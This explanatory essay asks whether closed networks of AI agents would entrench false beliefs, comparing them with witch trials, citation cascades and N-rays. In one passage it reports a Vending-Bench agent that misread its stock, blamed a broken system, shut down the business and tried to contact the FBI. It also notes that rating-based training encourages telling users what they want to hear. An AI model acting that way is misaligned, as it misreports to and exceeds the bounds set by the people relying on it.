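# Whether AI systems cut off from reality would produce self-reinforcing fictions, and how they compare with human information networks

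## What it means for an AI system to be cut off from reality

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn patterns from very large amounts of text and use them to produce more text. The first such models learned almost entirely from human writing, and people read most of their output. Developers now train models partly on text from other models, and companies set models to work in groups that exchange messages, keep shared records and act on them. Such a group is an information network, meaning people, documents or machines that pass information to one another and act on it. Churches, newspapers and stock exchanges are information networks too, and some of them have held false beliefs for a long time. The question is whether a network made up mostly of machines, with little information coming in from outside, would do the same, and more readily than people do.

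The historian Yuval Noah Harari, author of *Nexus* (2024), is the best known of those who fear that AI systems cut off from reality would produce self-reinforcing fictions. Radio and television spread stories faster but still relied on people at every step. The Spectator's *Yuval Noah Harari’s latest book constructs entire dystopian futures* relates his argument that computers, by contrast, can create stories themselves. The danger is roughly that one machine makes a claim, a second takes it as input and repeats it, and a third finds it in two places and treats it as well supported. If no step in the chain checks the claim against what it describes, nothing stops it from spreading.

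Others reply that AI outputs remain tied to reality because models learn from text that people wrote about a real world, developers test them on problems with known answers, and actions have results that agreement cannot change. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, partly supports this reply. It describes developers who alternate training with testing until a model meets the specification. After release, they continue this work by collecting user feedback and connecting the model to databases of recent facts. Whether a given system would produce self-reinforcing fictions therefore depends largely on which of these connections it lacks and on what one counts as a fiction.

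### How developers train a model, and what an agent adds

Training starts with predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) gives the example of a text that opens "New Orleans is in". The model assigns a probability to every token that might follow, and a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one. The training program compares this prediction with the token that actually came next and adjusts the model's weights, its internal numbers, to make that token slightly more probable. Developers repeat this over billions or trillions of examples. The model ends up with the right answer because most people who wrote about New Orleans had its location right, so its contact with the world is second-hand from the start.

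That stage is called pre-training. In the next, post-training, developers reward some of the model's outputs and penalise others. The reward can come from people who rate answers (reinforcement learning from human feedback) or, in mathematics and programming, from checking the answer against a known solution or running the code (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards). Passing a test depends on whether the code works, while a good rating depends on whether somebody liked the answer. Herrmann and Levinstein remark that training on ratings makes models better at telling users what they want to hear.

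An agent is a language model set up to take actions over many steps, with tools and often with a memory. The simplest version runs in a loop. The model reads its goal and recent history, calls a tool (for example, to send an email or check a cash balance), reads the result and repeats. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) used such a loop to test whether models could run a simulated vending machine. In most runs, the agent received only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history and had to rely on notes it had written for anything older.

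*LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) describes this loop in terms of the agent's belief state, its running picture of a world it cannot see directly. At each step, the agent updates this picture using its previous picture, its memory, its last action, the feedback on that action and any new observations. Information from outside enters only through the feedback and observations. If these are removed, or replaced with messages from other agents in the same position, the agent's picture at each step comes from its earlier picture, its memory and its own actions. This is a closed loop, in which a system's later inputs come mostly from its own earlier outputs or those of similar systems.

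### A working sense of "belief"

Philosophers dispute whether a language model can believe anything. Some sceptics say it cannot, because it only predicts sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein answer that this confuses what a model is trained to do with how it does it. Humans are partly products of a process that maximises reproductive fitness, yet they track the truth in some domains. A language model might too, because tracking the truth helps it predict text. Their argument shows only that belief is possible. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, find it plausible that models have degrees of confidence but judge the evidence inconclusive. They also warn that the usual ways of measuring a model's confidence may give false results even if models do have degrees of confidence.

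A modest sense of "belief" is enough for the question about isolated systems. A system believes a claim if it asserts the claim consistently, however the question is worded, and acts on it. Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested for this in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They took 500 cases in each of three settings (screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the hidden werewolf in a party game, and forecasting social science experiments) and gave each model 16 differently framed prompts about every case. Some prompts asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. They used some of the answers to estimate the model's degree of belief, a single number between 0 and 1, and then used that number to predict the other answers. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked cases in the right order roughly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The predictions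 were much less accurate for weak models, which often applied a different cut-off when the same choice was framed as a bet.

Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic can accept all of this and still deny that it is belief. Their test measures coherence, and a system can be perfectly coherent about something false. They also found that a belief depends partly on the conversation, not only on the model. When they had two models reason about a case several times and then asked for a probability, about half of the variation in the answers was associated with which stretch of reasoning the model had in its context. So agents with identical weights can believe different things, and agents that all read the same faulty record can come to share a false belief without any retraining.

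### Four kinds of isolation

An AI system can lose contact with the world in its training data, in what it observes during use, in the rewards that shape it, or in people's review of its work.

AI models are now commonly trained on data generated by models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that this synthetic data saves labour in post-training, and it describes distillation, in which a student model learns from the outputs of a stronger teacher model, sometimes from as few as 1,000 examples. How far this cuts a system off from reality depends on how much of its training data is synthetic and whether that data was checked before training. When a program checks the teacher's worked solutions, the check adds information the teacher did not supply. A student trained on unchecked essays gets only what the teacher already had, including its mistakes. Training successive generations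 of models on model output can lead to model collapse, a loss of variety and accuracy.

Isolation is easier to see when a system is in use. In November 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release. The model had no internet connection and its pre-training data ran only through 2024, and it kept answering that the year was 2024. News articles, images and search screenshots did not change the answer, according to Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’*. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* adds that the model's replies accused Karpathy of trickery. Once it had access to live information, it accepted the date and apologised.

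Karpathy was himself a source of new, correct information. Access to such information does little if the system discounts it. A user's forum post from early 2026, *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, gives examples in which web search was on, but the model's intermediate reasoning classed true news from 2026 as satire, simulation or a test. The user says the model nearly always reached a reasonable answer anyway, and these are anecdotes about one family of models. But they fit the scheme of Lin and colleagues, in which an agent's observations depend on its current belief state as well as on the state of the world.

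An AI system is closed off from reality when it computes its rewards from its own answers. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, call such rewards intrinsic. In a common version, the model answers the same question many times, and each answer earns 1 if it matches the most frequent answer and 0 if it does not, regardless of which answer is correct. He, Zuo and colleagues find that this training makes the model more likely to give the answers it already favoured, which helps when those answers tend to be right and fails badly when they tend to be wrong. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) sets out to explain when majority votes can replace verification.

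An AI system is cut off from reality when it has no outside check, meaning a test whose result it cannot settle by agreeing with itself, such as a measurement, a program run or a sale. The absence of human review is a poor guide to this kind of isolation. People supply an outside check when they investigate a claim, but a rater who has no way of looking it up can only judge whether it sounds right. A system can also stay in contact with reality without human review. For example, He and colleagues describe a method that rewards a model for correctly predicting the next word of existing text. Nobody labels the text, but it existed before the model made its guess.

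A system can be cut off from reality to different degrees, and it may be closed in one way and open in another. If a coding model learns mostly from synthetic problems but every solution is run on a real computer, its data is nearly closed while its rewards are open. Before its release, Gemini 3 had a person correcting it but was still a year out of date.

### False claims, conventions and degraded output

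A system that is closed enough may come to hold a false claim about the world. *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that belief differs from other representational states in that its standard of correctness is truth. A false belief is defective however many others share it. When a network repeats a false claim and treats the repetition as further evidence, the claim is a self-reinforcing fiction.

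Money is not a fiction in this sense, because a ten-pound note really is worth ten pounds as long as people treat it that way. Harari calls such things intersubjective realities, built by consensus, and he uses "inter-computer reality" for their counterpart among machines. If a group of agents settles on a name for an object, or on a token for trading favours, it has made a convention. A rough test for a convention is whether it would disappear if every member of the network changed its mind at once, as a currency would but the Moon would not. Conventions also give rise to ordinary factual claims, such as how many notes a bank has printed, whose truth doesn't depend on what the network believes.

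Output can also get worse. A model that repeats itself, garbles words or gives a different answer each time has no belief on the matter, because it asserts no claim consistently. Readers tend to notice gibberish more easily than a fluent and consistent error, which looks like any other statement.

### The delivery that never came

In an invented example, several agents run a shop from a shared stock ledger. One agent records deliveries, another orders goods, another sets prices, and another writes a summary each evening. The till automatically deducts sales from the ledger. On Monday morning there are 6 boxes of tea on the shelf, and the shop sells 3 a day. The deliveries agent reads a supplier's email promising 40 boxes that morning and enters them as received. The ledger now shows 46 boxes, but the delivery never comes.

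Customers buy the last 6 boxes on Monday and Tuesday. From Wednesday the shelf is empty and no tea sells, but the ledger still shows 40 boxes. Anyone walking past the shelf would understand why sales had stopped. The agents have only the ledger, in which 40 boxes and no sales look like a drop in demand. The pricing agent therefore cuts the price, and when the tea still doesn't sell, that seems to confirm the drop. The ordering agent cancels the next order and notes that the shop has 40 boxes too many, and the summary repeats the figure. An agent investigating on Friday finds 40 boxes in the ledger, the ordering notes and the summaries, and takes the agreement of three records as strong evidence. It is very weak evidence, because the notes and summaries got the figure from the ledger. If one record in twenty is wrong, three independent records will all be wrong one time in 8,000, but if two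 of them copy the first, all three will be wrong one time in twenty.

By now the false claim has produced another, that customers do not want tea. If the shop continues like this for several months, tea drinkers will shop elsewhere. The claim about demand will then be true, but the reason recorded in the ledger will still be wrong.

These agents may have learned from excellent human text, but they go wrong because they get no information about what is on the shelf and no person reviews their entries. If a developer later trained new agents on the shop's records, or rewarded agents for matching the ledger, the error would spread to the training data and the rewards as well.

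Suppose a person or a camera counts the shelves every Sunday after closing and finds no tea. If the count overwrites the ledger, the ordering agent buys tea on Monday, after the error has lasted a week and the shop has lost about 15 sales. This doesn't require smarter agents, but the rule for using the count matters as much as the count itself. If the agents file it as one more record, it contradicts three records that agree, and they may blame a faulty camera. Overwriting also corrects only the quantity. Somebody still has to account for the 40 missing boxes, and the ledger is consistent with either theft or a failed delivery. Settling that takes a different check, such as the carrier's proof of delivery. No count can check the shop's stock code for tea, because the code is whatever the agents agree to use.

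Real agents have made a similar mistake. Backlund and Petersson report that in one run of the vending-machine test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet assumed its orders had arrived before they had, and told a sub-agent to stock the machine with goods that were not there. The restocking failed, which gave the agent some outside evidence of its mistake, but it blamed a broken system, wrote to an imaginary executive team and declared the business closed. When the $2 daily fee kept coming off its account, it tried to contact the FBI. That model is long out of date, and over five runs it earned more on average than the one human who tried the task, so the episode was far from typical even then. Managing stock is still not trivial for agents. In *AutoVend* (2026), which gives each agent 20 vending machines and a shared warehouse to manage, four of five agents did worse than a rule-based inventory program, though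 poor forecasting could explain that result as easily as a false record.

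## How human networks came to hold false beliefs and to drop them, 1486–2019

People have made the same mistake as the agents in the shop, counting several copies of one claim as several pieces of evidence. The European witch trials, which Harari also discusses in *Nexus*, are among the deadliest examples. Between 1450 and 1750, courts prosecuted about 90,000 people for witchcraft and executed about 45,000 of them. Many of the accused confessed in detail to things that cannot have happened.

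### How courts produced evidence of witchcraft

Europeans had believed in harmful magic for centuries, but for most of the Middle Ages the authorities rarely pursued suspected witches. In the fifteenth century, theologians and inquisitors began to argue that witches had made pacts with the devil and were conspiring against Christian society. Doten-Snitker, Pfaff and Hsiao (2024), in *Ideational Diffusion and the Great Witch Hunt in Central Europe*, describe this as a reinterpretation of the social world. Under the new view, rulers had a duty to fight village sorceresses, who had previously been seen as a nuisance at worst.

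The Dominican inquisitor Heinrich Kramer put the new theory into a handbook, the *Malleus maleficarum*, which he published in Speyer in 1487 (1486 by some accounts). He included a papal bull, an imperial decree and the approval of Cologne's theologians to make it look authoritative. Kramer and later manual writers urged secular judges to torture suspects, detain them indefinitely and accept hearsay and dreams as evidence, all of which legal procedure ordinarily forbade.

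A court that followed such advice could generate evidence for the theory it was applying. A judge who had read that witches worked together would ask a suspect under torture who her accomplices were. She could stop the pain by confessing and giving names, and because her answers followed his questions, her story resembled the one in the handbook. The people she named became suspects, and their confessions resembled hers for the same reason. A dozen matching confessions looked like independent testimony to a magistrate in the next town, although the details came from the handbook the judges had read. An innocent suspect would have given much the same confession as a guilty one, so the confessions were almost useless as evidence.

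Careers also came to depend on convicting people of witchcraft. In 1484 a chaplain in Ravensburg called in Kramer to investigate women blamed for strange weather and an outbreak of plague. The investigation ended with two executions. The chaplain then obtained a recommendation from Rome and a better post in nearby Isny, where he promoted a hunt that killed dozens. Rulers later appointed specialist witch commissioners, who presented themselves as learned experts and would not have been needed in a town where they found no witches.

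Doten-Snitker and colleagues tested whether the *Malleus* and the example of neighbouring towns helped witch trials spread. They used the trial records in Leeson and Russ's *Witch Trials* (2018) to find when, if ever, each of 553 cities in and around the Holy Roman Empire held its first trial. Most of the cities were small, and about a quarter ever held a trial. The researchers then estimated how the odds of a first trial in a given year varied with the number of editions of the *Malleus* published in the previous ten years, the number of people on trial nearby in the same period, and the city's position in the trade network.

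When the number of recent editions rose from about one to nearly three, the odds of a first trial rose by 30%. Cities close to recent trials were more likely to start their own, and so were cities with many trading partners. The largest estimate was for how well connected a city's trading partners were. An increase of one standard deviation on that measure multiplied the odds by about 13. That figure changes a good deal when the analysis leaves out the other measures of trade, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size.

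The estimate for the handbook is also less secure than it looks, because it compares years rather than places. Every city has the same count of recent editions in a given year, and distance from the printer made no difference. Some other change during the same decades could therefore explain part of the estimated effect. Printers might also have been meeting an existing demand for persecution. Doten-Snitker and colleagues reply that only five of the nine cities that printed the *Malleus* held trials, and that three of those five held none after 1489. The evidence from neighbouring towns is stronger, and it fits their historical account, in which magistrates took their neighbours' trials as a sign that the threat was real. They found no link between trials and unusual temperatures or rainfall, which counts against the older idea that towns blamed witches for failed harvests.

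### How citation strengthened a weak claim

Scientists publish their evidence so that others can inspect it, but a claim can still gain authority from repetition. *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (Greenberg, 2009) traced one belief through the medical literature on inclusion body myositis, a disease that weakens the muscles. Many researchers held that patients' muscle fibres produce β amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, and that it damages the fibres. At least 200 journal articles had stated this, and the belief influenced which treatments doctors tried.

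Greenberg, a neurologist, searched the PubMed database for every English-language paper that discussed the belief and found 242. He traced 675 citations that these papers used to support their statements about it. He separated papers with relevant experimental data from reviews, animal and cell experiments, and everything else, and classed each citation as supportive, neutral or critical. A second investigator checked the data extracted from 17% of the papers, including all those with primary data.

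He then ranked the papers by authority, using the kind of calculation that search engines use to rank web pages. The ten most authoritative papers all took the claim to be true, but only four contained data on whether the protein was in patients' muscle. Those four came from a single laboratory, and two probably reported mostly the same data. None of the four counted how many fibres were affected, and their reagents could not reliably distinguish β amyloid from the larger protein it comes from.

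Six other papers had data that weakened or contradicted the claim. Three independent laboratories had examined 35 patients and found no affected fibres in 28. The other seven had five or fewer, in samples that typically contain thousands of fibres. Two more of the six papers came from the laboratory behind the four famous ones. Its researchers had found related molecules in regenerating muscle from patients with other diseases, so the molecules were not unique to this one. Yet the four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to primary data, and the six critical papers shared the rest.

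Some papers also misreported the work they cited. One laboratory had found none of the protein in three of five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two, yet three later papers cited this result as confirmation. Others presented guesses as fact. One paper had suggested that deposits of β amyloid "may represent early changes" in the disease, and a later one cited it for the claim that the deposits come before other damage. Greenberg found 37 citations in support of that timing, nine of them to papers that did not mention timing.

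Most of the growth came through review articles. Greenberg counted citation paths, chains in which one paper cites a second, which cites a third, and so on. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations rose sevenfold, to 636, while supportive paths rose 777-fold, to 220,553. Critical citations reached 21, with 28 paths. The path count exaggerates how much was written, because a review that cites four papers and is cited by ten later ones adds 40 two-step paths without any new experiment. But the paths do show where readers would end up if they followed the references. Four reviews by one research group lay on 95% of all paths, and a reader who relied on them would have been unlikely to find the critical data.

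The belief also helped researchers raise money to study it further. Greenberg requested 27 grant proposals that the US National Institutes of Health had funded, and received nine. Eight of them contained the same kinds of selective or inaccurate citation, and in some, applicants used these citations to justify the proposed work.

Greenberg did not test whether the claim was true, so his paper is evidence of how a claim can gain more authority than its data support, but not of a self-reinforcing fiction. He also studied only one belief, so we cannot use his counts to estimate how common the problem is. His simulation is good evidence that selective citation mattered in this case. When he altered the network so that authors who supported the claim also acknowledged the critical data, five of the six neglected papers became authorities as well.

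### How reasonable people can copy a mistake

Greenberg suggested that the amyloid belief might be an information cascade. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that a crowd can settle on the wrong choice even if everyone in it reasons correctly and nobody wants to conform. Its model assumes only that people choose in turn and see what others chose but not why.

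Suppose doctors decide one after another whether to adopt a new operation. The operation is either better or worse than the alternative, and at the start both are equally likely. Each doctor has private evidence, perhaps from a few patients, that is right two times in three. Each also sees what every earlier doctor chose, but not their evidence. A doctor who thinks the two options are equally likely to be better tosses a coin.

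The first doctor has only her own evidence, so she follows it. The second can infer her evidence from her choice. If his own evidence agrees with hers, he makes the same choice, and if it conflicts, the two cancel out and he tosses a coin.

If one of the first two doctors adopted the operation and the other rejected it, their choices give the third doctor no information on balance, and she follows her own evidence, as the first doctor did. If both adopted it, the first doctor's evidence must have been favourable, and the second's probably was, although he may have adopted on a coin toss. Together these outweigh one unfavourable result, so the third doctor adopts the operation whatever her own evidence suggests. Her choice therefore gives the fourth doctor no new information, so he is in the same position and also adopts, as does everyone after him. This is a cascade, in which the private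 evidence of the third and later doctors has no effect on anyone's decision.

The chance of a wrong cascade follows from the first two choices. Suppose the operation is better. The first doctor adopts it with probability 2/3. If he does, the second adopts it when his own evidence is favourable (2/3) or when it is unfavourable and the coin goes that way (1/3 × 1/2), which makes 5/6 in all. Both are therefore right with probability 2/3 × 5/6 = 5/9. By the same reasoning, both are wrong with probability 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9. In the remaining 2/9 of cases they disagree, and the process starts again with the third doctor. The share of crowds that settle on the worse option is therefore 2/9 ÷ 7/9 = 2/7, or about 29%.

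For private evidence that is right with probability *p*, the long-run chance of a wrong cascade is

(1 − *p*)(2 − *p*) / 2(1 − *p* + *p*²).

Even when the evidence is right nine times in ten, 6% of crowds go wrong.

In the two-in-three case, a single doctor who ignored everyone else would be wrong 33% of the time, so a profession of any size does only slightly better than one of its members. Three doctors who each decided alone and then took a majority vote would be wrong 26% of the time, which is less often than the cascade. With 101 doctors, the vote would be wrong less than 0.1% of the time. The doctors in the cascade have the same evidence between them, but they can't use it because they see each other's choices too early.

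Doctors who understand the model will not be very confident. A third doctor who follows the first two despite unfavourable evidence should put the chance that adoption is right at only 5/9. The thousandth doctor with unfavourable evidence should give the same estimate, because the choices in between carried no information. A cascade is therefore fragile, and a public report slightly less reliable than one doctor's private evidence can be enough to make people consult their own evidence again.

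This differs from a self-reinforcing fiction because the doctors in the model do not count repetition as evidence. If they did, every adoption would make them more confident, and one contrary report would have little effect on a large crowd. Real people probably fall somewhere between these two cases. Greenberg noted that cascades in medicine may last longer than the theory predicts, and his own data suggest a simpler reason for this, which is that hardly anyone hears of the contrary reports.

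### N-rays and the missing prism

In 1903 René Blondlot, a French physicist in Nancy, reported a new kind of radiation that he called N-rays. According to the magazine Skeptic, several other laboratories, mostly in France, also reported observing them. Citizendium's wiki article *N Ray* puts the number of confirmations in the dozens. Many leading physicists outside France could not detect the rays. The Skeptic's *The Blondlot Bombshell* says that some of them met at the 1904 meeting of the British Association for the Advancement of Science and chose one of their number, Robert Wood of Johns Hopkins University, to visit Nancy. Wood was an expert in optics who had previously exposed fraudulent spiritualists.

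Observers looked for N-rays in the dark, judging by eye whether a dim glow had changed. One of Blondlot's demonstrations used an aluminium prism, which supposedly spread the rays into a spectrum. Wood could see no spectrum. The American Physical Society's *September 1904* describes how he secretly removed the prism and asked Blondlot to repeat the observation, and Blondlot reported the same pattern as before. With no prism to bend the rays, the pattern could only have come from what Blondlot expected to see. This was an outside check because the prism's absence did not depend on what observers agreed they saw.

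The confirmations from other laboratories were weak evidence because the observers all used a method prone to the same mistake. They knew where the glow should appear and looked for it at the limit of what the eye can see. Statisticians call errors correlated when different sources tend to make them on the same questions, and twenty observers with correlated errors may be hardly better than one.

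Blondlot's laboratory had photographs as well as visual reports, and the experimenters shifted the screens around during an exposure to rule out accidental differences. In Wood's letter to *Nature*, which Kook Science's *N ray* appears to reproduce, he objected that the person moving the apparatus knew about each change. That person might unconsciously hold the photographic plate in one position a fraction of a second longer, so the experimenter's belief could affect even a photograph. Wood proposed that the experimenter repeat the work jointly with two of the physicists who had failed to find the effect.

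*Nature* published Wood's letter on 29 September 1904, a week after he sent it. His visit had lasted about three hours. According to Citizendium, Blondlot never accepted that he had been mistaken. The correction did not depend on his agreement, because other physicists could read what Wood had done and repeat it.

### Whether researchers should share less

The cascade model suggests that people should sometimes keep their opinions to themselves for a while. Bikhchandani and colleagues recommend that a doctor giving a second opinion not be told the first, and suggest that society may benefit from separate groups that compare conclusions only later. In *The communication structure of epistemic communities* (2007), the philosopher Kevin Zollman ran computer simulations of a model that two economists had devised, and reached a related result for researchers, who share their data as well as their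 choices.

In a medical version of the model, doctors choose between a familiar treatment and a new one that is slightly better. Each doctor uses whichever currently looks better, records the results, and shares them with the colleagues she is in contact with. Suppose the first few patients on the new treatment do badly by chance. If every doctor sees those results, they may all return to the familiar treatment. Nobody then collects more data on the new one, and the error becomes permanent. If only two or three doctors see the bad results, others continue with the new treatment and have time to discover that it works.

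Zollman found that in some contexts a community was more reliable when its members knew less about each other's results. The more reliable communities were also slower to reach the right answer.

*In Epistemic Networks, is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) examined how often this happens by varying the numbers in the model, and found that Zollman's result held for only some of the values. *What is the Zollman effect?* (2020) summarises their conclusion that the effect arises only for hard problems, where the better option is difficult to tell from the worse. It also explains that the effect is weaker in larger groups, because accurate results from elsewhere soon outweigh a run of bad luck in one place. Rosenstock and colleagues call reducing contact between researchers "a robustly poor recommendation".

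They have the stronger case on practical advice, since a research community rarely knows in advance that its problem lies in the narrow range where sharing less helps. Zollman's mechanism still shows that a group can share all its data honestly and get stuck. The two models seem to give opposite advice, since doctors in the cascade model would do much better if they shared their evidence as well as their choices, whereas in Zollman's they sometimes do better by sharing less. They differ because every doctor in the cascade model automatically receives a piece of evidence and then wastes it, while in Zollman's model evidence about the new treatment comes in only as long as somebody keeps trying it. A hospital that paid a few doctors to continue with the unpopular treatment could share everything and avoid the trap.

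### What corrected the errors, and how long it took

In theory, a little public evidence makes a crowd much less likely to settle on the wrong choice. Bikhchandani and colleagues considered a line of 1,000 people whose private evidence is right three times in four. They calculated that 81% of such crowds end up with the right choice if there is no public evidence. An average of one public report, no more reliable than one person's private evidence, raises this to 86%, and ten reports raise it to 98%. The calculation assumes that everybody sees each report and is free to act on it.

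Human institutions often failed on one of those two points. For decades, surgeons fairly routinely removed children's tonsils without support from controlled studies. Millions of children had the operation, and some died from it. Bikhchandani and colleagues treat this as a likely cascade, partly because the rate depended so heavily on where a child lived. In 1938 some regions of England had half the national rate and others three times as much, and investigators could find no explanation except differences in medical opinion. An English medical committee called the operation a ritual performed "for no particular reason and with no particular result". Even so, in the late 1960s and the 1970s surgeons in New England were still performing it six times as often as surgeons in Sweden, though the rate did eventually fall.

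Witch-hunting also had early critics. Before Kramer wrote the *Malleus*, Church authorities had obstructed his campaigns and accused him of baseless persecution. He aimed the book at princes and their courts, over whom those critics had less influence. The trials peaked about three generations after the book was first printed. Leeson and Russ estimate that about 80,000 people stood trial between roughly 1520 and 1700, 60% of them between 1560 and 1630.

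Spain, Italy and Portugal largely avoided witch trials, and cities in the Hanseatic League, a trading alliance, had 82% lower odds of starting them than other cities in Doten-Snitker and colleagues' analysis. The Hanseatic cities may have had legal experts who were reluctant to accept the manuals' standards of evidence. But free and imperial cities, which also governed themselves and should have had such experts too, had almost six times the odds of other cities. The Hanseatic cities were also farther from the places that printed the *Malleus*. So self-government alone did not prevent trials, and there is little evidence that legal experts did. Other scholars argue that strong central governments suppressed the trials, which would mean that correction came from officials who could overrule local courts.

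In each successful correction, someone who did not need the belief to be true was able to check it and to reach people who could act on the result. Wood could do both, and belief in N-rays lasted little more than a year. The researchers who failed to find β amyloid in muscle had access to patients and published their findings, but their colleagues had little reason to repeat a negative result. Greenberg points out that journals favour positive findings and that funding bodies want a strong hypothesis based on existing literature. A researcher who joined the prevailing view could expect more papers and grants, even if the view was mistaken. Twelve years of contrary data had changed very little by the time Greenberg counted the citations.

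The amyloid question remained open after his analysis. Benveniste, Stenzel and colleagues (2015), in *Amyloid deposits and inflammatory infiltrates in sporadic inclusion body myositis*, argued that inflammation comes first and the muscle degenerates afterwards. Lilleker, Hodgson and colleagues (2019), in *Florbetapir positron emission tomography*, used scans to identify amyloid in patients' muscles and to distinguish the disease from a related one. A 2021 review, *Autophagy and Tau Protein*, still lists protein clumps that include β amyloid among the hallmarks of the disease. The scans bear on whether amyloid is present, which the six neglected papers had put in doubt, but they do not settle whether it damages the muscle or accumulates there after something else has damaged it.

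## What theory said about isolated beliefs and chains of learners, 1932–2007

Robert Wood could test Blondlot's claim because he had something to compare it with besides other physicists' reports. Philosophers have asked more generally whether the fact that a set of beliefs fits together perfectly is a reason to accept them when nobody compares any of them with the world. Psychologists asked what happens to a belief when each person learns it from the one before. They eventually reached a mathematical answer, which applies even to learners who reason correctly about what they hear.

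### The fairy tale and the textbook

In the early 1930s, several philosophers in Vienna disagreed about whether scientific knowledge rests on reports of observations, as was traditionally thought. Otto Neurath and others argued that these reports are as fallible as anything else in science, because an observer can lie or misremember and a printer can make a mistake. They concluded that scientists should be free to discard an observation report that conflicts with everything else they accept. Moritz Schlick thought this reduced truth to agreement among statements, a view known as the coherence theory of truth.

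Schlick (1934), in *The Foundation of Knowledge*, objected that a fairy tale can also be free of contradictions. Suppose somebody invents a bizarre world and sets it on a distant star, where no observation could conflict with the story. If coherence is the test of truth, the story is as true as a historical report or a chemistry textbook. The same holds even when the story contradicts the textbook, because its inventor can demand that the chemists change their book, and the coherence theory gives them no grounds to refuse. This is now known as the isolation objection.

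Coherence also does not determine a single set of beliefs. When two reports conflict, we can restore consistency by dropping either one. Two people who start with the same conflicting reports can therefore end up with consistent sets of beliefs that contradict each other.

One repair is to keep the statements that would be most disruptive to give up, which might mean siding with the majority of investigators. Schlick argues that we accept a fact of geography reported by many people because we know how people come to make such reports and trust that process. By the same reasoning, the three agreeing records in the tea shop were worth very little.

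Schlick then imagines that all books and teachers agree with each other but contradict what he has seen himself. Majority rule would require him to give up his own observations. He says he would never do so, and would sooner regard everyone else as "dreaming fools".

That goes too far, because Blondlot could have given the same answer to the physicists who saw no N-rays, and he would have been wrong. Schlick's account of how science uses observation is more helpful. In his example, a scientist predicts that anyone who points a telescope in a certain direction at a certain time will see a star line up with the cross wires. Somebody looks, and the prediction succeeds or fails. Schlick held that the observation is certain at that moment but becomes a hypothesis like any other once the observer writes it down, because the record may be wrong.

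Schlick's colleagues did not accept that any observation was certain. *Hidden Agendas* describes how the dispute came to focus on a guidebook that gave the number of spires on a cathedral. Schlick thought he could check the guidebook by looking at the cathedral. Neurath, Rudolf Carnap and Carl Hempel reportedly regarded comparing a statement with a building as bad metaphysics.

They were right that observers make mistakes, but the isolation objection does not depend on observations being certain. Looking at the cathedral is useful because the guidebook does not determine what the visitor will see. Schlick's distinction between an observation and its record also still holds. Once an agent enters a shelf count in a ledger, it becomes one more entry that other agents can copy, misread or ignore.

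### What coherentists replied

Few philosophers now defend coherence as a definition of truth, and the debate has shifted to whether coherence can justify a belief. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentism in Epistemology* defines strong coherentism as the view that a belief is justified if and only if it belongs to a coherent system. The isolation objection applies here too, because on this view someone who believed every word of a well-constructed fairy tale would be justified.

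A coherentist can respond by requiring the system to keep taking in beliefs that its owner did not infer from other beliefs, such as those that come from looking at a shelf, and to give them enough weight to force changes in the others. A fairy tale fails this condition because nothing anyone sees can alter it. But a system can appear to meet the condition when it does not. The deliveries agent in the shop, for example, treated a supplier's email as an observation. So the condition has to be about where the system's inputs really come from, which the system may be unable to discover by inspecting its own beliefs.

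The American philosopher Donald Davidson gave a bolder reply in 1983. He argued that a person's beliefs cannot be mostly false, because of how beliefs get their content. He called his position a coherence theory of truth and knowledge, although Brons argues in *Putnam and Davidson on Coherence, Truth, and Justification* (2016) that it is better understood as a theory of justification.

Suppose a linguist meets a speaker of an unknown language. She notices that he says a certain word when a rabbit runs past, and concludes that it means something like "rabbit". To do this, she has to assume that he is usually right about such things, and that his beliefs in simple cases are about whatever regularly causes them. If she supposed that he was wrong about nearly everything, she could not assign meanings to his words. As Davidson put it, "Communication begins where causes converge" (quoted in Bueno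 2005). Simonelli explains that children learn their first language in a similar way, by learning to say words in the situations where they are appropriate.

If this is right, coherence does provide a reason for belief, because most of anyone's beliefs must be true and a belief that fits well with the rest is probably true too. *Conceptual schemes*, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes this as a limit on how much falsity a coherent set of beliefs can contain.

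John McDowell, in *Mind and World* (1994), objected that Davidson's picture left thought as "a frictionless spinning in a void". He tested this picture on a brain in a vat that receives from a computer the same signals an ordinary brain receives from the senses. On Davidson's view, according to McDowell, the brain's beliefs are mostly true, but they are about the computer's electronic states, which cause them. McDowell did not find this reassuring, because an interpreter can exchange one environment for another without the believer noticing any difference. If a belief that feels exactly like mine about a dog could be about an electrical impulse, I seem to know less than I thought about what I believe.

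Byrne (1996), in *Spin Control*, thinks Davidson can answer the objection. Davidson could hold that what an experience is like depends on what it represents, in which case the brain's experiences would not feel like ours. Or he could deny that the brain in the vat has a mind to interpret. Byrne points out that McDowell himself had written that brain activity does not prove that there is a mind. Each answer requires a controversial theory of experience, so the objection at least shows how much Davidson has to assume. A related dispute is whether a language model's words refer to things in the world.

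A more important limitation for isolated networks, which Byrne notes, is that Davidson's argument might show that a system of beliefs is justified without showing that any individual belief is. Nearly all the shop agents' beliefs could be true, including that tea comes in boxes and that the shop sells it, while the belief about the 40 boxes is false. The argument also depends on past contact with the world. A group that learned its words in the ordinary way and then lost contact would still mean rabbits by "rabbit", so it could be wrong about how many rabbits there are now. Its errors could accumulate for some time before an interpreter had any reason to doubt what its words meant.

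### Passing stories and curves along a chain

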